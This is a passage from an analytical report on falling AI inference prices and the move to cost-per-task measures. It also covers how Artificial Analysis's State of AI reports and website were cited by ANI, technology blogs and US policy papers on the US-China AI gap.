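*Cost-of-Pass* (2025), by Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues, also accounts for wrong answers by measuring the expected cost of a correct solution. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs 20 cents. Gundlach and colleagues report that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 and 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024.

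Prices have fallen most slowly when measured by list price, with no capability threshold. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that list prices halve every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-tier ones. These rates don't account for the better models that buyers within each tier got each year.

| Study | What fell | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
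| Stanford HAI | Price per token at GPT-3.5's MMLU score | About 20-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| *Cost-of-Pass* | Cost of a correct answer in mathematics | 3.2- to 24.5-fold |
| Du | List price within a tier | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

The year-end edition's 128-fold fall is well within Epoch's range but far above the rates that account for the number of tokens used. For a buyer who wants the same work done for less, a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year is probably the better guide to 2024 and 2025, with faster falls for abilities that only the best models had a year earlier.

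Gundlach and colleagues found, however, that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because setting records took bigger models and longer reasoning. The rates are uncertain because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holders, but the increase is consistent with the token counts in the reports.

### The move to cost per task

The year-end edition charted the total cost of running the Artificial Analysis index. In June 2026, with version 4.1 of the index, Artificial Analysis began to publish a cost per task for every model, which is the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks in it. The calculation includes the discount for cached input, which is text that the provider has recently processed and charges less for. GPT-6 Astra's discount is 90%. The discount matters for agents because they resend much of the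 same text at every step.

The first figures ranged from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 44, to $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. GPT-5.5 cost $0.99 and Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.78, although their scores were only a point apart.

A model with a lower list price can cost more per task than one with a higher price. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's mid-priced line, would cost more per task than the larger Opus 4.8 once promotional pricing ended, while scoring two to three points lower. Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results on the index, but it still cost more because its prices were 2.5 times as high.

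By this measure, too, a given level of capability was still getting cheaper quickly in 2026, even with tokens counted. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that near-frontier capability had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. GPT-5.6 Sol scored within a point of Claude Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.5 scored 54 at $0.31 per task, while GPT-5.5 had scored 55 at $0.99. The lowest cost per task for a score of 51 fell from $0.32 to $0.21 in about a week.

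Like the index score, though, cost per task depends on which tests are in the index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a single task in AA-Briefcase, which simulates long office projects, costs $17.79 for Opus 5 and $22.30 for Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is about eight times that model's average cost per task in the July index. AA-Briefcase joined the index in September. Artificial Analysis currently averages costs by index weight, and AA-Briefcase's weight is 15%, so a $17.79 task would add about $2.67 to a model's cost per task even if prices stayed the same.

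By November 2026, Artificial Analysis had replaced its chart of blended prices with one of cost per task and another of output price, both at score thresholds on the newer Progress Index. At most levels of spending per task, no other model then scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same week, scored slightly higher than its predecessor and cost about 17% less per task.

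## How the reports were cited

Few citations of the State of AI reports are known. An Indian news agency covered the Q1 edition, and at least three bloggers and technology sites summarised one edition or another. Policy analysts in Washington have also used Artificial Analysis's work, but they took it from the company's website. More citations may well exist, particularly in newspapers and subscribers' internal documents.

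It helps to separate three ways of drawing on the company's work:

- A report citation names an edition, or clearly relies on one, and repeats its findings.
- A website citation points to the live index or another page whose contents change over time.
- Data reuse takes the company's scores or prices into somebody else's chart or calculation.

Only citations of the reports, rather than of the Artificial Analysis website, are evidence that the reports had influence. The website had been online for about a year before the first 2025 report, and people would probably cite it just as often if the reports didn't exist.

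### The ANI story

The news agency Asian News International (ANI) published its story on 4 June 2025. The Tribune's *Chinese AI surge shapes global landscape in Q1 2025* (2025) and LatestLY's *Chinese AI Surge Shapes Global Landscape in Q1 2025* (2025) carry the same text. The Tribune says that the story came from a syndicated feed and that its staff did not edit it, so the two articles count as one citation.

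ANI stayed close to the slides, and its paragraph on countries repeats one slide's commentary almost word for word. ANI reported that American labs hold the top four places on the index, all with reasoning models, while China leads among non-reasoning models, and labs elsewhere are improving but don't compete at the frontier. ANI was right to keep the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models, because without it a headline writer could have announced either an American or a Chinese lead.

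Other parts of the story lost more on the way.

| Subject | ANI | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models | DeepSeek's V3 leads | V3 leads, "followed closely" by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick |
| Price since September 2024 | Down "over 32 times" | Down about 32-fold for models scoring above 50 |
| Price since March 2023 | Down more than 1,000-fold | Down more than 1,000-fold at the level of the original GPT-4 |
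| Text-to-speech | Models "improved significantly" | Models "continued to incrementally improve" |
| Agents | Not mentioned | One of six major trends |

The price figures were cited least accurately. Artificial Analysis had tied the 1,000-fold and 32-fold drops to different levels of capability, but ANI left out the levels and wrote that costs had plummeted. A reader would assume that both figures describe the same price, and could divide 1,000 by 32 to conclude that it fell about 31-fold between March 2023 and September 2024. The slides don't support that calculation. It would be accurate to say that the lowest price of a model scoring above 50 on the index fell about 32-fold between September 2024 and spring 2025.

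ANI also left out the index version, the data window and any margin of error. The missing version mattered little, because ANI quoted no scores that a reader might compare with those in another edition. The version was also easy to miss, because Artificial Analysis names it only once in the deck, on a chart about token use.

The age of the data mattered more, because the latest date on the slides is 6 May and ANI published four weeks later. On 28 May, DeepSeek released its R1 update, which Artificial Analysis ranked level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a point above xAI's Grok 3 mini in its second China deck. The claim that American labs held all top four places was therefore probably out of date a week before ANI repeated it.

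China's lead among non-reasoning models was small enough to need a margin of error, but the slides don't give one that ANI could have copied. In the second China deck, the March version of V3 scores 53 in a chart and 52 in a table, while Llama 4 Maverick scores 51. The lead was thus one or two points, and the margin of error on a difference between two models is about 1.4 points. The only hint of this on the slides was the phrase "followed closely", which ANI left out.

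### Summaries on technology sites

The technology channel DataFunTalk also summarised the Q1 edition in *2025 AI Landscape*. The summary lists a "thousand-fold drop in inference cost" among the main trends, again without the GPT-4 threshold. Its title describes "inference models" as dominant, but Artificial Analysis wrote about reasoning models. This is probably a translation error, since Chinese uses the same word for both.

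The second China deck was cited more precisely. *How China's AI Labs Are Closing the Gap with the US*, by AI Info Trend, gives the deck's full name and lists the seven benchmarks in the index, so a reader can work out the version. The blogger enkrateialucca published notes on the Q3 edition. These summaries show that the free editions circulated among people who follow AI closely, but not that anyone used them to make a decision or settle an argument.

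### Policy documents

A staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, makes the most detailed use of Artificial Analysis's numbers of any government document. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that China's open-weight models and its manufacturing strengthen each other, because cheap, open models spread quickly, their use in factories generates data, and the data improve the next models. In Luong's view, American export controls mainly restrict the training of large models and do little about this cycle.

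Luong used data from Artificial Analysis's live leaderboard, as it stood on 1 February 2026, to show how cheap Chinese models are. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on the index, but Kimi K2.5 had a blended price of $1.20 per million tokens, about a quarter of GPT-5.2's $4.81. Luong handled some of this data reuse carefully, defining the blended price and giving a date of access, but the paper doesn't name the index version. The date points to version 4.

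However, the two models were level only in the configuration of GPT-5.2 that scored 47. Luong does not give its reasoning setting, but it was most likely a lower one, since GPT-5.2 had scored 51 at its highest reasoning effort when version 4 launched in January. Luong goes further in a table of Chinese labs, saying that Kimi K2.5 "offers the lowest cost for the highest performance capability". This is wrong on the index's own scores, because three American models had already scored higher.

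The comparison also leaves out token use. If Kimi K2.5 needed twice as many tokens as GPT-5.2 for the same work, it would cost half as much, not a quarter. Chinese models may still be much cheaper, but this comparison doesn't show by how much.

Luong also supports the statement that American models later overtook Moonshot's with an endnote linking to a page on the company's site that compares Gemini 3 Pro with an earlier Kimi model. But Luong used Epoch AI's index for the overall gap between the United States and China. The paper cites none of the State of AI reports.

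A month later, Artificial Analysis was cited in Congress again, this time by a researcher at the Brookings Institution. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that China's best models lag the American frontier by "several months or more". A chart credited to Artificial Analysis accompanies this claim, but the credit links only to the company's home page, so a reader can't tell the chart's version or date. Chan used the lag to argue that America is ahead in raw capability while China concentrates on efficiency, adoption and robotics, and that export controls are therefore only part of an answer. His estimate is reasonable, since it agrees with most measurements from outside Artificial Analysis. It probably doesn't come from the second China deck, which gave a shorter lag of "less than three months".

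### Similar numbers from other sources

Other well-known estimates of the US–China gap are independent of Artificial Analysis, although they are easy to confuse with its findings. The security company Recorded Future put the gap at three to six months on 8 May 2025, before the second China deck existed. Its *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) is based on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

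Recorded Future also found that DeepSeek's R1 had briefly cut the gap to "under three months" in January 2025, by matching OpenAI's o1. But it dates o1 to September 2024, four months before R1. The shorter figure seems to come from its table of ratings, where R1 had 1,357, just above the 1,355 of o1-preview in September. The next American model to pass that level was a Gemini model in November, two months before R1. Whether the lag was two months or four thus depended on a difference of two rating points, which means users would prefer the higher-rated model about 50.3% of the time.

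Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measured the gap using ratings from the same site, now called Arena. In March 2026, the top American model had a rating of 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464. Stanford HAI expresses this as a lead of 2.7% and concludes that the gap has "effectively closed". A percentage is an awkward way to compare such ratings, because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave all the predicted votes unchanged but shrink the lead to 1.6%. A 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. That is a small advantage in a single vote, but it doesn't measure how many months it would take to catch up, so it doesn't contradict Chan's "several months".

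The "three months" figure therefore has at least three origins: Recorded Future's low point for China in January 2025, Artificial Analysis's figure for China in late May, and Epoch AI's estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models. When a writer gives the number without a source, we have no good reason to attribute it to the State of AI reports.

### Why the website gets cited instead

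Researchers have reused Artificial Analysis's data more than they have cited its reports. The price studies by Gundlach and colleagues and by Epoch AI both relied on its prices, and bloggers have used its scores to measure how far open-weight models lag. Its database therefore gives the company a good deal of influence over what people believe about AI prices. These price studies also can't serve as fully independent checks on the reports, since an error in the company's records would carry over into all of them.

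The website has the practical advantages of being free and current. Artificial Analysis sends readers of the year-end edition to the live site for the latest results. In the Q3 edition, it writes that media, research and government institutions trust its "public platform", which refers to the website, not the reports.

A drawback of citing a live page is that it can change. The leaderboard that Luong consulted in February 2026 now uses a newer version of the index, so a reader who follows the link will find different scores. For a claim about 2025, a deck is the better source because its contents are fixed, provided the writer says which deck.

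### A loose claim, rewritten

The headline of the second China deck shrinks easily to "China is three months behind". A version that a reader could check would be:

> In late May 2025, China's best publicly released language model trailed the American frontier by less than three months on version 2 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, measured by the time between releases of models with similar scores (State of AI: China, Q2 2025 highlights edition, preliminary draft).

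Citing the edition lets a reader find the slide and see that Artificial Analysis marked it as a draft. The date shows that the claim about China describes a single week, and Grok 4 widened the gap again six weeks later. Readers also need the index version, because R1's score of 68 shouldn't be compared with scores from a later edition. Naming the measure distinguishes the gap in months from the two-point gap in scores in the same deck. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain how it counted the months, but it plotted the scores by release date, so it probably meant the time between releases.

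Two smaller corrections are just as important. The first restores "less than three months", an upper limit that the loose version turns into an estimate. The second replaces "China", which could also refer to the country's chips, investment or image models, with "best publicly released language model".

A newspaper could use a shorter sentence: "In May 2025, China's best public language model was less than three months behind America's on one widely used index." Artificial Analysis now compares countries over time on its Progress Index, so a claim about late 2026 needs a new measurement and the name of that index.
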